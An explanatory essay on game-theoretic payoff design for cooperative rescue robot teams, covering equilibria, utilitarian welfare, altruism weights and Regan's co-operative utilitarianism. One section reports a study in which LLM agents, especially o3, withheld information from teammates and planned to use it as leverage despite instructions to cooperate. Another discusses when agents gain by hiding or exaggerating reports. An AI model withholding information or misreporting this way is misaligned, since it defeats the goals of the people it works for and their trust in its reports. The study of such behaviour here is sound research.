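# Utilitarian welfare objectives in cooperative robot teams: rescue operations with a shared goal

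## A rescue team as a game with one shared payoff

Engineers who send several robots into a disaster area have to decide what each robot should try to achieve. They can give all the robots the same goal of maximizing the team's total result, such as the number of people rescued. Economists call this kind of total utilitarian welfare. Engineers can instead have each robot maximize its own results. This choice can change where the robots go, and so how many people survive, even when the robots have the same sensors, map and skill. Game theory, the mathematical study of how independent decision-makers affect one another, can be used to work out when that happens.

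In a small example, two robots reach a disaster with two sites. Site A has 6 trapped people and site B has 2. Each robot has time for only one site, and both choose at the same moment. One robot can rescue everyone at a site, so a second robot there adds nothing. The best plan is to send one robot to each site, which rescues all 8 people.

Extra robots can add little to a rescue team, though the assumption that a second robot adds nothing exaggerates this effect. *PA-SaR* (2026) simulates rescue operations in which ten victims move around a map with a fire. Increasing the team from four robots to six raised the mean number of rescues only from 3.08 to 3.35, over 100 runs at each team size.

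An agent is anything that chooses actions, here a robot. A payoff is a number that ranks outcomes by one agent's measure, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a game as a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule that assigns every agent a payoff for every combination of actions. If two robots each choose between two sites, there are four combinations.

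### Each robot earns its own rescues

Suppose each robot earns one point for every person it rescues, and two robots at the same site split the points equally. The table gives robot 1's payoff, then robot 2's, then the number of people rescued.

| | Robot 2 goes to A | Robot 2 goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes to A** | 3, 3 (6 saved) | 6, 2 (8 saved) |
| **Robot 1 goes to B** | 2, 6 (8 saved) | 1, 1 (2 saved) |

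If robot 2 goes to A, robot 1 gets a payoff of 3 by going to A and 2 by going to B. If robot 2 goes to B, robot 1 gets 6 at A and 1 at B. An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff while the others' actions stay fixed, so robot 1's best response is A in both cases. Because the table is symmetric, the same holds for robot 2. Both robots go to A and save 6 people.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices that no single agent can improve on, by its own measure, by changing only its own choice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats this definition as a condition to check cell by cell. With both robots at A, either one would drop from 3 to 2 by leaving, so neither leaves. With one robot at each site, the robot at B gets 2 and would get 3 at A, so it moves. With both at B, either one would go from 1 to 6 by leaving.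 Both robots at A is therefore the only equilibrium, although another cell has more survivors.

The good plan fails because the robot at B gains 1 point by switching to A. When it switches, the other robot loses 3 points and the two people at B are not rescued, but the switching robot's calculation includes only its own gain.

A radio link would not help. Robot 2 could promise to take site B, but site A would still give it a higher payoff, whatever robot 1 did. Shoham and Leyton-Brown make the same observation about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents who each follow their own payoff both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The rescue example differs because the robots would not both gain by moving from "both at A" to the split. One robot's payoff would rise from 3 to 6, and the other's would fall from 3 to 2. The two people at site B would object to the equilibrium, but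 they are not players in the game.

The equal-share rule does not always fail. If site B held 4 people, a robot there would earn 4, compared with 3 for sharing site A, so the robots would split up on their own. With 6 people at A, the rule sends both robots there only when B holds fewer than 3.

Robots that choose in this way are self-interested agents, meaning that each picks its actions to raise its own payoff, whatever happens to the total. Shoham and Leyton-Brown use the term more broadly. For them, a self-interested agent doesn't necessarily wish harm to others or care only about itself. It acts on its own description of which states of the world are good, and that description can include good things happening to other agents. In this sense, every agent in game theory is self-interested, even one that counts only the team's total. The narrower sense, in which a robot's payoff comes from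 its own rescues, is more useful for comparing rescue teams.

### Both robots earn the total

This game has the same sites, people and robots as the previous one, and only the payoffs differ. Each robot earns one point for every person the team rescues, no matter which robot did it. Each cell of the payoff table needs only one number because both robots receive the same payoff.

| | Robot 2 goes to A | Robot 2 goes to B |
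|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes to A** | 6 | 8 |
| **Robot 1 goes to B** | 8 | 2 |

If robot 2 goes to A, robot 1 gets 6 by joining it and 8 by going to B. If robot 2 goes to B, robot 1 gets 8 at A and 2 at B. Each robot's best response is now to go to the site the other did not choose. The equilibrium cells are therefore the two with one robot at each site, and in both the team saves 8 people. The robot at B would now lose two points by moving to A, whereas under equal shares it gained one.

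A robot of this kind is a team-minded agent, meaning that its only goal is the team payoff, the single number that measures how well the whole team did. A common-payoff game is one in which all agents receive the same payoff from every outcome. Some authors call it a "team game" or, as in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017), an "identical-interest game". That paper also describes how to make one by giving every agent the full team objective as its own.

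The shared total removes the robots' reason to crowd into A. It doesn't determine which robot should take which site, since both ways of splitting up are equally good. In larger problems, robots that share a payoff can also get stuck in a plan that none of them can improve alone, even though a better plan exists.

### Adding up payoffs

Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the payoffs of everyone who counts. For n agents with payoffs u₁ to uₙ,

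W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, or W = Σ uᵢ for short.

Under the equal-share rule, this sum in every cell equals the number of people saved: 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 2 = 8, 1 + 1 = 2. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) calls payoffs that add up to the team's objective in this way "budget-balanced". W is therefore highest when the robots split up, but self-interested robots do not split up.

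When each robot's payoff is the team's total, the sum of payoffs counts every survivor twice, giving 16 for a split, 12 for both at A and 4 for both at B. This doesn't change the ranking of the plans. Garrido-Merchán states that in any common-payoff game, maximising utilitarian welfare is the same task as maximising the shared reward. "Optimal" therefore has a clear meaning for such a team, but it needs more explanation when agents have different payoffs.

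"Utilitarian" here means that the robots' payoffs are added together. It does not imply that robots have wellbeing, or that a robot with a payoff of 6 is happier than one with a payoff of 2. The moral concern is for the people under the rubble, and the payoffs only count rescues. They can be added because one point stands for one rescued person in both robots' accounts. Other ways of combining payoffs can rank the outcomes differently. Under equal shares, a rule that compares the lowest robot payoff would prefer "both at A" (3) to the split (2), even though "both at A" gives the robots more even payoffs by leaving two more people behind.

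### The objective, the program and the result

It is easy to confuse what the designers value, what each robot is programmed to maximise, and what the team achieves. In the two-site example, the designers always value the number of people saved. They change only the robots' payoffs, and the number saved rises from 6 to 8.

Seaton and Brown (2021), in *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games*, distinguish the objective, the agents' utility functions and the equilibrium in a model that includes the two-site example as a special case. Each agent picks one site (a "resource" in the paper) from those open to it, and every site has a value. The designers' objective is the total value of the sites that at least one agent picks, with each site counted once however many agents pick it. A system designer also gives each agent its own utility function. The equilibrium follows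 from these utility functions and may or may not score well on the objective.

Economists usually use game theory to predict what firms or voters will do, taking their interests as given. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) describes engineers who instead start from the result they want and choose payoffs that should lead the agents to it. This does not imply that the agents are rivals. A robot rewarded only for its own rescues may belong to an operator who cares only about the victims. The operator might choose that payoff because, for example, a robot can count its own rescues without hearing from the others. In some problems, a well-chosen payoff that differs from the objective also comes with a better guarantee.

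The choice is harder than the two-site table suggests, because designers usually make it before they know what the disaster will be. In *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017), the designer must commit to a rule for dividing a site's value among the agents there without knowing which agents will take part, which sites there will be or what each is worth. A designer who had tested equal shares only on cases with 4 people at site B would find no fault with them.

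Simulated rescue work has the same gap between objective and program. *DC-Ada* (2026) puts four robots in a space scattered with debris, where each victim's health declines with time. A run counts as a success if the team rescues at least two victims within 500 steps. The robots, however, are rewarded for finding victims and covering new ground as well as for rescues. The extra rewards are sensible, because a robot rewarded only for completed rescues might wander for a long time without any signal that it was making progress. But finding victims and exploring are only proxies for what the designers value, so the rescues have to be counted separately, since a high reward is not by itself evidence that people were saved.

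The step from program to result also needs its own check, because robots can reach an equilibrium that is far from the best outcome. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium has a total payoff of 2, while the best outcome has a total of 6. A designer who asks only for equilibrium accepts the lower payoff without noticing.

### Cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive settings

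Researchers classify situations with several agents by how far the agents' payoffs agree. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an introductory course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes fully cooperative settings, where what is good for one agent is equally good for the others, from fully competitive ones, where it is always bad for the others. In all other settings, called mixed-motive, the agents' goals partly agree and partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the same categories but defines the cooperative one slightly more broadly, requiring only that a rise in one agent's payoff always goes with a rise in the others'. A team in which one robot earned the team total and another earned twice that total would therefore qualify.

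The two-site example can belong to any of these classes, depending on the payoffs. It is fully cooperative if each robot's payoff is the team total. With equal shares it is mixed-motive, because both robots do better together at A (3 each) than together at B (1 each), but each does best with A to itself. It is fully competitive if each robot's payoff is its own rescues minus the other's. A split then gives 4 to the robot at A and −4 to the robot at B, while sharing either site gives both 0. The robot at B therefore moves to A to raise its payoff from −4 to 0, and the team saves 6 people instead of 8. Because these payoffs sum to zero in every cell, utilitarian welfare calculated from them is the same for a plan that saves 8 people as for one that saves 2.

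The robots and the sites were the same in all three versions. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) similarly claim in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* that whether agents that learn from rewards learn to cooperate or compete depends directly on how the designers define the reward functions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course asks students to place warehouse robots on the scale from cooperative to competitive, and I doubt anyone can do it from a description of the robots' job alone.

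Games of pure conflict are rare. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of 144 distinct games for two players with two actions each, the overwhelming majority of which contain some common interest. For rescue teams, the important distinction is between fully cooperative and mixed-motive games, and a small change in payoffs is enough to turn the first into the second. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of a football team whose players all want to win. If each player is also paid for every goal he scores, the game becomes mixed-motive, because each now has a reason to take the shot himself.

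In the rescue game, that bonus gives each robot the team total plus b points for every person credited to it, with robots at the same site splitting the credit equally. If the other robot is at A, joining it earns 6 + 3b and going to B earns 8 + 2b. As long as b is below 2, B is still the better choice, so the robots split up and rescue all 8 people, although they no longer agree about which of them should go to A. Once b is above 2, both go to A again.

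## What a robot does differently when only the team's payoff counts

In the two-site example, changing the payoff sent one robot to a different site. The same change also affects how a robot acts when its own loss would help a teammate, how it responds to a teammate's requests, and how it reports what it has found.

### Taking a risk for a teammate

Suppose three trapped people lie beyond an unstable corridor. Robot 2 could reach them by a safer route, but only with a map that robot 1 can make by driving into the corridor with its camera on. The corridor then has a 50% chance of collapsing on robot 1, which would otherwise go on to rescue four people elsewhere. On average, the trip allows three rescues and prevents two (half of four).

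If robot 1 earns one point for each of its own rescues, it stays out, because the trip loses it 2 points on average and robot 2 gets the credit for the three people. If robot 1 earns the team total, it goes in, because the trip is worth 3 − 2 = 1 point on average.

The team-minded robot's survival matters to its payoff only through the people it could still rescue, so by its own measure it gives nothing up, though an observer might call this self-sacrifice. For the same reason, the robot isn't reckless. If the chance of collapse were 80%, it would stay out, because the expected loss would be 3.2 rescues and the trip brings only three. Operators who also care about the price of a new robot have to subtract that price from the team payoff, because nothing else in the robot's program accounts for it.

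Self-interested robots may also take risks. Robot 1 would take the same 50% risk if it could rescue the three people itself and get the credit. The two kinds of robot act differently here only because the risk lowers one robot's expected payoff while the rescue raises another's.

### Helping when it earns nothing

A self-interested robot is indifferent to helping a teammate when helping doesn't affect its own payoff. Suppose robot 2 asks for part of a map, and robot 1 can send it without reducing the number of people it rescues itself. Sending the map and ignoring the request are then both best responses for robot 1. If robot 1's payoff is instead the team total, sending the map is the only best response whenever it lets robot 2 rescue at least one more person.

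Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, tested whether agents that run on large language models help each other when helping costs them nothing. Ten copies of the same model played for 20 rounds. Each held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each of which needed four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked, and they kept a copy of whatever they sent. An agent earned revenue only from the tasks it completed itself, but all ten were instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

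A simple program completed about 204 tasks by always asking, sending and submitting. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of that ceiling, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65% and o3-mini reached 50%. OpenAI's o3, a more capable model than o3-mini, reached only 17%. These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about newer ones. The results still show that telling an agent to maximise a total is different from giving it the total as its payoff.

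To separate unwillingness from incompetence, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the ceiling, so it could evidently ask for what it needed and finish its tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. About 39% of o3's private notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, while none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling is weaker. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but fell from 50% to 17% of the ceiling when the requests were automated. Reluctance to share doesn't obviously explain that drop, but trouble handling many requests might.

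Giving the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half the maximum. The bonus gives even a self-interested agent a reason to help. Spelling out the procedure (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) raised o3's output by 83% and roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's. Neither change did much for the models that already cooperated well.

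### Reporting honestly

Robots in a rescue team depend on each other's reports, and a common payoff seems to remove any reason to lie. The argument has two premises:

1. The sender and the receiver get the same payoff from every outcome.
2. The receiver acts on the report as well as it can.

Therefore a false report cannot raise the sender's payoff.

Let U(a, s) be the payoff that both robots get when the receiver takes action a and the true situation is s. If the sender reports s truthfully, the receiver picks the action that maximizes U(a, s). A false report either leaves that choice unchanged or leads to one that is no better, so the sender gains nothing by lying. For example, if site X holds four people, site Y holds one, and robot 2 can visit only one of them, it goes to X after a truthful report. If a false report sends it to Y instead, the team rescues three fewer people.

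The first premise fails when robots earn credit for their own rescues. Suppose robot 1 finds five people and can rescue three of them alone before time runs out. With help from robot 2, which has nothing else to do, it could rescue all five, and the two would split the credit equally. Robot 1 earns 2.5 if it reports the find and 3 if it hides it. A self-interested robot hides it, and two people die. A robot that counts only the team's payoff compares 5 with 3 and reports the find. Robot 1 may still report even if its payoff doesn't exactly match the team's. If it earns the team total plus a bonus of b per person credited to it, it gets 5 + 2.5b for reporting and 3 + 3b for hiding, so it does better by hiding only when b is above 4.

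The second premise can fail even when the robots share a payoff perfectly. Suppose robot 2's software sends it only to sites with at least five reported people. Robot 1 has found four, and there is nobody else to rescue. Robot 2 will stay where it is if robot 1 reports four, but will come and save them if it reports five. Robot 1 therefore exaggerates because doing so raises the team's payoff. Punishing the exaggeration would make things worse, so designers should change robot 2's threshold instead.

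The claim that truthful reports serve the team best also assumes, without stating it, that a report can carry everything relevant the sender knows. If robots can send only a headcount, and robot 1 sees that the floor at site X will give way before anyone can arrive, its best message is the false report that X holds nobody, because that sends robot 2 to Y, where it can save someone. If the message format had a field for hazards, the truthful report would be best again.

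Finally, a report helps only if the receiver acts on it. If robot 1 sends random messages and robot 2 ignores them, neither can raise the team's payoff by changing only its own behaviour, so useless communication is an equilibrium even with a common payoff. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the meaning of messages in advance.

Yadav and colleagues point to formal work by Emmons and colleagues (2024) in which withholding information can be rational when information is limited, even in "assistance games", where a person and an AI assistant share the person's payoff. The argument for honesty is therefore strong for a small team with well-designed receivers and a rich message format, and weaker when any of these conditions is not met.

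### What self-interested searchers do with a find

An agent can benefit from hiding a find even when it has no credit to protect. *Joint search with self-interested agents and the failure of cooperation enhancers* (Rochlin, Sarne and Mash, 2014) models several agents looking for a good option, such as a cheap way to travel to a conference. Each agent bears the cost of its own looks, but at the end all of them can use the best option found. A self-interested agent compares the cost of another look with its own expected gain, while a fully cooperative agent compares it with the expected gain to the whole group.

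With numbers, suppose there are five agents, each of which can look once at a cost of 0.3, and the options have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected best value after one look is 1/2, after two looks 2/3 and after three looks 3/4. If one agent is already looking, a second look would bring each agent 1/6. That is less than 0.3, so no other self-interested agent joins in. But the group as a whole would gain 5/6 from the second look and 5/12 from a third, both of which are worth the cost. A fourth would bring only 1/4. A cooperative team therefore sends three searchers where self-interested agents can settle on one. (The paper puts the best number at two for this cost, but its own formula gives a total of 2.73 for two searchers and 2.85 for three.)

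Once an agent announces a good find, the others have less reason to keep looking. Rochlin and colleagues conclude that a self-interested agent loses by disclosing a good value during the search. In their model, reports are compulsory and always true, so the study identifies a motive for concealment but doesn't show any agent concealing a find.

For cooperative agents, Rochlin and colleagues prove that sharing finds during the search, rather than only at the end, raises the expected total payoff whenever the best plan uses several searchers over more than one period. For self-interested agents, sharing during the search could raise or lower payoffs, even when honesty was compulsory. It raised each agent's expected payoff slightly in one example with two agents, from 0.922 to 0.925, but lowered it in a wide range of settings with three. Adding a searcher could also lower payoffs. Three self-interested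 agents with search costs of 0.2 each had an expected payoff of 0.464. When a fourth joined them with a search cost of 0.45, their expected payoff fell to 0.453, because each relied more on the others. In this model, many travellers can use the same good route, but at a rescue site only one robot gets to rescue a given person. A robot credited per rescue would therefore have two motives to stay silent, since silence would keep the others searching and keep the find for itself.

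### Altruism as a matter of degree

Designers can also choose something between a self-interested robot and a team-minded one. They can give robot i the payoff

vᵢ = uᵢ + Σ gᵢⱼ uⱼ,

where uᵢ is the robot's own payoff, the sum runs over all its teammates j, and gᵢⱼ is an altruism weight, which sets how much robot i counts robot j's payoff against its own. With every weight at 0 the robot is self-interested. With every weight at 1 it maximises utilitarian welfare.

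In the corridor case, the trip costs robot 1 two points and brings robot 2 three.

| Altruism weight | Change in robot 1's payoff | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | refuses |
| 0.5 | −2 + 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 | refuses |
| 1 | −2 + 3 = 1 | accepts |

The robot's decision changes at a weight of 2/3 on its teammate's rescues. At 0.5, it counts those rescues but still turns down a trip that would save one more person overall.

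The robot accepts a cost c to give one teammate a benefit b when g × b is greater than c. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton proposed in the 1960s to explain why animals help their relatives at their own expense. In his version, the costs and benefits are changes in reproductive success, and the weight is r, the genetic relatedness of the two animals. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, applied the rule to engineered agents by replacing reproductive success with how much of its task an agent completes. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the rule to danger, letting an agent accept more risk to protect a more critical neighbour.

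Simulated robots have evolved to follow Hamilton's rule without being programmed to. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) describes groups of eight robots that pushed food items to a wall. For each item, a robot could keep the reward (c) or give it up to provide a benefit (b) that the other seven split equally. Small neural networks controlled the robots, and those of the more successful robots were more likely to pass to the next generation, with random changes. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five values of c/b and ran 20 populations for each combination over 500 generations. Sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and stayed rare when r was smaller. When the two were equal, the average level of sharing stayed close to its starting point of one half.

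*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes an experiment that comes closer to the choice between a robot's own rescues and the team's. Ten robots could push small tokens alone or large tokens together. A small token gave one point to the robot that pushed it, and a large one gave one point to each of the ten. Large tokens were worth ten times as much to the group but no more to the individual, and they were harder to move. Unrelated robots always specialised in the small ones. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that related robots evolved to push the large ones together. The robots did not weigh benefits against drawbacks themselves, because their behaviour was shaped by selection over generations. A designer can directly set how much weight a robot gives the team's payoff, but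 has to decide how large that weight should be.

### How much altruism is enough

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add the same share α of total welfare W to every agent's payoff, so that agent i maximises uᵢ + αW. They define a game's selfishness level as the smallest α for which an outcome that maximises W becomes an equilibrium.

In the two-site example, with equal shares, the robot at B gets 2 and would get 3 at A. The total is 8 if it stays and 6 if it moves. With the added share, staying is at least as good as moving when

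2 + 8α ≥ 3 + 6α,

which means that α must be at least 1/2. The robot at A has no reason to move for any α, since it would go from 6 to 1. The selfishness level is therefore 1/2. Apt and Schäfer show that one can find it directly by dividing what the tempted agent gains by what the total loses, here (3 − 2)/(8 − 6). The football-style bonus in the previous section had the same threshold in another form: the team total plus 2 points for each of one's own rescues ranks the outcomes exactly as one's own rescues plus half the team total does.

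A robot that adds half the team's total to its own payoff counts its own rescues again, so its payoff is 1.5 times its own rescues plus 0.5 times its teammate's. Its altruism weight for the teammate is therefore 1/3 rather than 1/2. The corridor case needed 2/3, so no single weight below 1 is high enough for rescue work in general, though a weight of 1 is enough in both cases.

A low selfishness level guarantees that some equilibrium is best, but bad equilibria may remain. At exactly α = 1/2 in the two-site example, it is still an equilibrium for both robots to go to A, because each gets 6 there and would also get 6 by moving to B. The guarantee is also useful only if the payoffs add up to what the designers care about. In the fully competitive version of the example, the payoffs always add up to zero, so every outcome counts as a best one and the selfishness level is 0, even though the robots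 leave two people behind.

Sometimes no share of the total payoff is large enough to make the best joint outcome an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer calculate an infinite selfishness level for their version of the tragedy of the commons, in which agents overuse a shared resource. In a public goods game, where each agent decides how much to pay into a common fund, the level is finite but rises with the number of agents, because each agent receives a smaller share of the benefit from its own contribution.

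### Weighting robots by their value

So far a teammate's payoff has counted at most as much as the robot's own. Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, allow it to count for more. Their robots explore an area with known hazards. Each robot i has a value λᵢ, a positive number that stands for its importance to the mission. Its own payoff is the information it gathers, minus a penalty for covering the same ground as others, minus λᵢ times the danger along its route. The altruism weight that robot i gives to robot j is the ratio of their values:

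gᵢⱼ = λⱼ/λᵢ.

In Butler and colleagues' example, two robots have a value of 40 and two have a value of 15. A low-value robot gives a high-value one a weight of 40/15, or about 2.67, while a high-value robot gives a low-value one a weight of 0.375. A low-value robot would therefore accept any loss below 8 to bring a high-value robot a gain of 3, but a high-value robot would refuse a loss of 2 to bring a low-value robot the same gain.

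These weights have a useful mathematical property. Let Φ be the value-weighted total, Φ = Σ λᵢuᵢ, and suppose that robot i changes its route while the others keep theirs. Writing Δ for the change in a quantity, robot i's altruistic payoff changes by

Δvᵢ = Δuᵢ + Σ (λⱼ/λᵢ) Δuⱼ,

with the sum over its teammates. Multiplying both sides by λᵢ gives

λᵢΔvᵢ = λᵢΔuᵢ + Σ λⱼΔuⱼ = ΔΦ.

Because λᵢ is positive, robot i's payoff rises exactly when Φ, the value-weighted total, rises. Game theorists call a game with this property a weighted potential game. The robots can therefore take turns changing their routes to raise their own payoffs, and Φ never falls. No central planner has to choose the routes, but each robot needs information about its teammates' planned routes.

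Even with this property, the robots can get stuck at a plan that no single robot can improve, although a better plan exists. Butler and colleagues add assumptions under which the process leads to the highest possible Φ. The result is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan makes one robot better off without making another worse off. The theorem requires that a finite list of numbers describe each route and that the set of permitted routes be closed, bounded and convex (any blend of two permitted routes is also permitted). Φ must be smooth and strictly concave over all the robots' routes together, so that it has a single peak. The robots must also update one at a time, and each must find its exact best response.

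The exploration problem that Butler and colleagues study probably doesn't meet all of these conditions. A hazard in the middle of an area often leaves a good route on either side and worse routes between them, so Φ can have more than one peak. The robots in the experiments also find only approximate best responses, by improving their routes in small steps. Butler and colleagues prove a weaker result that doesn't need a single peak overall, but it still assumes exact best responses and guarantees only a plan that no robot can improve alone.

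The simulations used four robots in a rectangular area, 3 units by 2, with two hazards. Each robot repeatedly planned four waypoints, at most 0.2 units apart. The researchers ran 50 trials for each of five combinations of robot values and compared altruistic robots with selfish ones, whose weights were all 0. Both kinds reduced the map's uncertainty by a similar amount. The most consistent gain was that the altruistic robots generally kept farther apart, so they duplicated less of each other's work. When robot values were high or mixed, the altruistic robots also had a lower value-weighted risk. In the illustrated run, the low-value robots explored near the hazards so that the high-value ones could stay away.

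These results come from one map, with the same hazards and starting positions in every trial. The trials differed only in small random changes to the initial routes used for planning. Teams whose robots differed in value were not compared with teams whose robots gave every teammate a weight of 1, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the unequal weights and how much from altruism of any kind.

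Butler and colleagues also ran the planner on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a robot test facility at the University of California, Irvine. The planner produced waypoints in real time, standard controllers steered the robots towards them, and a safety filter prevented collisions. The robots gradually reduced the map's uncertainty while keeping a safe distance from one another. The experiment shows that physical robots can carry out the plans, but it doesn't test whether altruism improves the plans.

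### Low-value robots take the risks

The ratio λⱼ/λᵢ leads the team to send a cheap scout ahead of a scarce medical robot, which is sensible and needs no special rule. But it also makes the team's behavior depend heavily on how the designers choose λ, the value of each robot. In Butler and colleagues' model, λ multiplies the danger in each robot's own payoff and then multiplies that payoff again in Φ, so danger is weighted by the square of the robot's value. Danger to a robot of value 40 therefore counts about seven times as much as danger to a robot of value 15 (40² = 1,600 against 15² = 225), although the first robot is less than three times as valuable.

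Φ also differs from utilitarian welfare unless all the robots have the same value. Suppose the payoffs count rescues and λ reflects the price of the robots. If a robot of value 15 gives up five rescues so that a robot of value 40 can make two more, Φ rises by 2 × 40 − 5 × 15 = 5, but three more people die. A designer who wants to save as many people as possible shouldn't weight rescues by the price of the robot that performs them.

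If robots have no wellbeing, a cheap robot that goes into danger isn't treated unfairly, but the people around it might be. When low-value robots do most of the work in the most dangerous district and break down there, its residents are the first to lose their rescuers.

A plain team payoff can also send the less valuable robot into danger, even with equal weights. Suppose either of two robots could map the corridor, with the same 50% chance of being destroyed in a collapse. The first would later rescue four people and the second ten. Sending the first would lose two expected rescues and sending the second would lose five. The benefit is three rescues either way, so only the first robot should go. If the first robot turned out to have the team's last working thermal camera, its expected rescues would go up and the decision could change. A fixed λ would not reflect that change. Butler and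 colleagues plan to study weights that adapt to a robot's remaining energy, its condition and any capability the mission depends on.

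## Why rescuers with the same goal can fail to coordinate

Giving every robot the team's payoff removes conflicts of interest, but a robot may still not know what its teammates are about to do, and sometimes its best action depends entirely on that. Two robots can therefore have the same goal, know all the payoffs, choose sensibly and still leave people behind.

### Two robots and a beam

Suppose ten people are trapped in a stairwell with a heavy beam across the exit, and a robot stands at each end of the beam. If both robots lift, all ten get out. If neither lifts, six can squeeze through the gap under it. If only one lifts, the beam slides and closes the gap, and nobody gets out. The robots have to choose at the same time, and each earns one point for every person the team saves.

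| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 keeps still |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 lifts** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 keeps still** | 0 | 6 |

The numbers come from Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), in which two agents, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or leave it alone. If both push, they produce 10 units of good. If neither does, they produce 6, and if only one does, they produce none.

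The game has two equilibria, one in which both robots lift and one in which neither does. If both are lifting, neither can do better by stopping. If neither is lifting, a robot that starts alone reduces the number of survivors from six to none. The two-site example also had two equilibria when the robots shared a payoff, but those were equally good, whereas here one saves four fewer people than the other.

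What a robot should do depends on how likely it thinks its partner is to lift. Call that probability p. Lifting saves 10p people on average, and keeping still saves 6(1 − p). Lifting is better when

10p > 6 − 6p, so 16p > 6, so p > 0.375.

A robot with no information about what its partner will do might set p at 0.5, and it would then lift. But suppose each robot has seen the other get hit and estimates a 0.3 chance that its partner will lift. Lifting would then save 3 people on average and keeping still would save 4.2, so both keep still. Each robot then observes that its partner didn't lift, which it had estimated was likely.

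### Each does its best and the pair does not

Regan uses this case to argue against act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other act available to the agent would have had better consequences in the circumstances. Those circumstances include whatever the other agents do.

1. An agent satisfies act utilitarianism if none of its other available acts would have led to a better outcome, given what everyone else does.
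2. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff's best available act is not to push, which gives 6 units instead of 0.
3. If Whiff doesn't push, the same is true of Poof.
4. So if neither pushes, both satisfy act utilitarianism.
5. They could have produced 10 units by both pushing.

Therefore everyone can satisfy act utilitarianism while the group misses its best result.

If the pair reaches the best joint result, each agent must have done the best act available to it. Otherwise, one of them could have produced a better result by acting differently. Regan concludes that the best result requires every agent to satisfy act utilitarianism, but that their doing so doesn't guarantee it.

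The problem also affects large groups. Regan discusses Gerald Barnes's example of a dictator who rules 1,000 people and would fall if 500 of them revolted at once. A smaller revolt would fail, and the rebels would be executed. If nobody revolts, all 1,000 people satisfy act utilitarianism, because revolting alone would have done no good, even though together they could have ended the tyranny.

It seems obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push. Regan doesn't dispute this, but he denies that act utilitarianism makes it obvious, since both equilibria satisfy the theory. Assuming that the other agent is equally likely to do either thing works with the original beam numbers, but not in general. For example, robot 1 might be strong enough to hold the beam alone while five people get out, while robot 2 alone still saves nobody. If each robot assumes a 50% chance that its partner will lift, robot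 1 expects to save 7.5 people by lifting and 3 by keeping still, so it lifts. Robot 2 expects 5 from lifting and 5.5 from keeping still, so it keeps still. As a result, five people get out, fewer than in either equilibrium.

### Why judging acts is not enough

One alternative is to tell each agent to do its part in the best plan for everyone, but this can be disastrous if an agent doesn't follow the rule. If both robots follow it, all ten people get out, but if robot 2 keeps still, robot 1 lifts anyway and nobody gets out.

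Regan wants a theory that works in both situations. He calls a theory adaptable if the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best result they can together, given how everyone else behaves. He then proves that a large class of theories, which he calls "exclusively act-oriented", can't be adaptable. Such a theory permits one or more acts in each situation, and an agent satisfies it by doing any of them, whatever its reasons. The permitted acts may depend on what other agents do.

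The proof assumes that some theory is both adaptable and exclusively act-oriented, and derives a contradiction. Suppose robot 2 keeps still. The theory must permit robot 1 to do something, but it can't permit lifting, because robot 1 would then satisfy the theory while saving nobody, when it could have saved six. Keeping still is therefore the only permitted act, and robot 1 satisfies the theory just by doing it. The same reasoning applies to robot 2 when robot 1 keeps still. So if neither robot lifts, both satisfy the theory. But together they save six people when they could have saved ten, so the theory isn't adaptable.

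The proof assumes that an adaptable theory never permits an agent to do worse than it could have done alone. The definition guarantees this only for the whole group of agents who satisfy the theory. Regan fills the gap by noting that if one member could have improved the outcome alone, the group's result wouldn't have been its best.

A theory can avoid the proof's conclusion by requiring robots to decide in a certain way as well as to perform a certain act. Two robots that keep still don't necessarily satisfy such a theory, because they may not have decided in that way.

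### Regan's co-operative procedure

In Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, an agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best result. It then does its part in the best plan for itself and those others, treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed.

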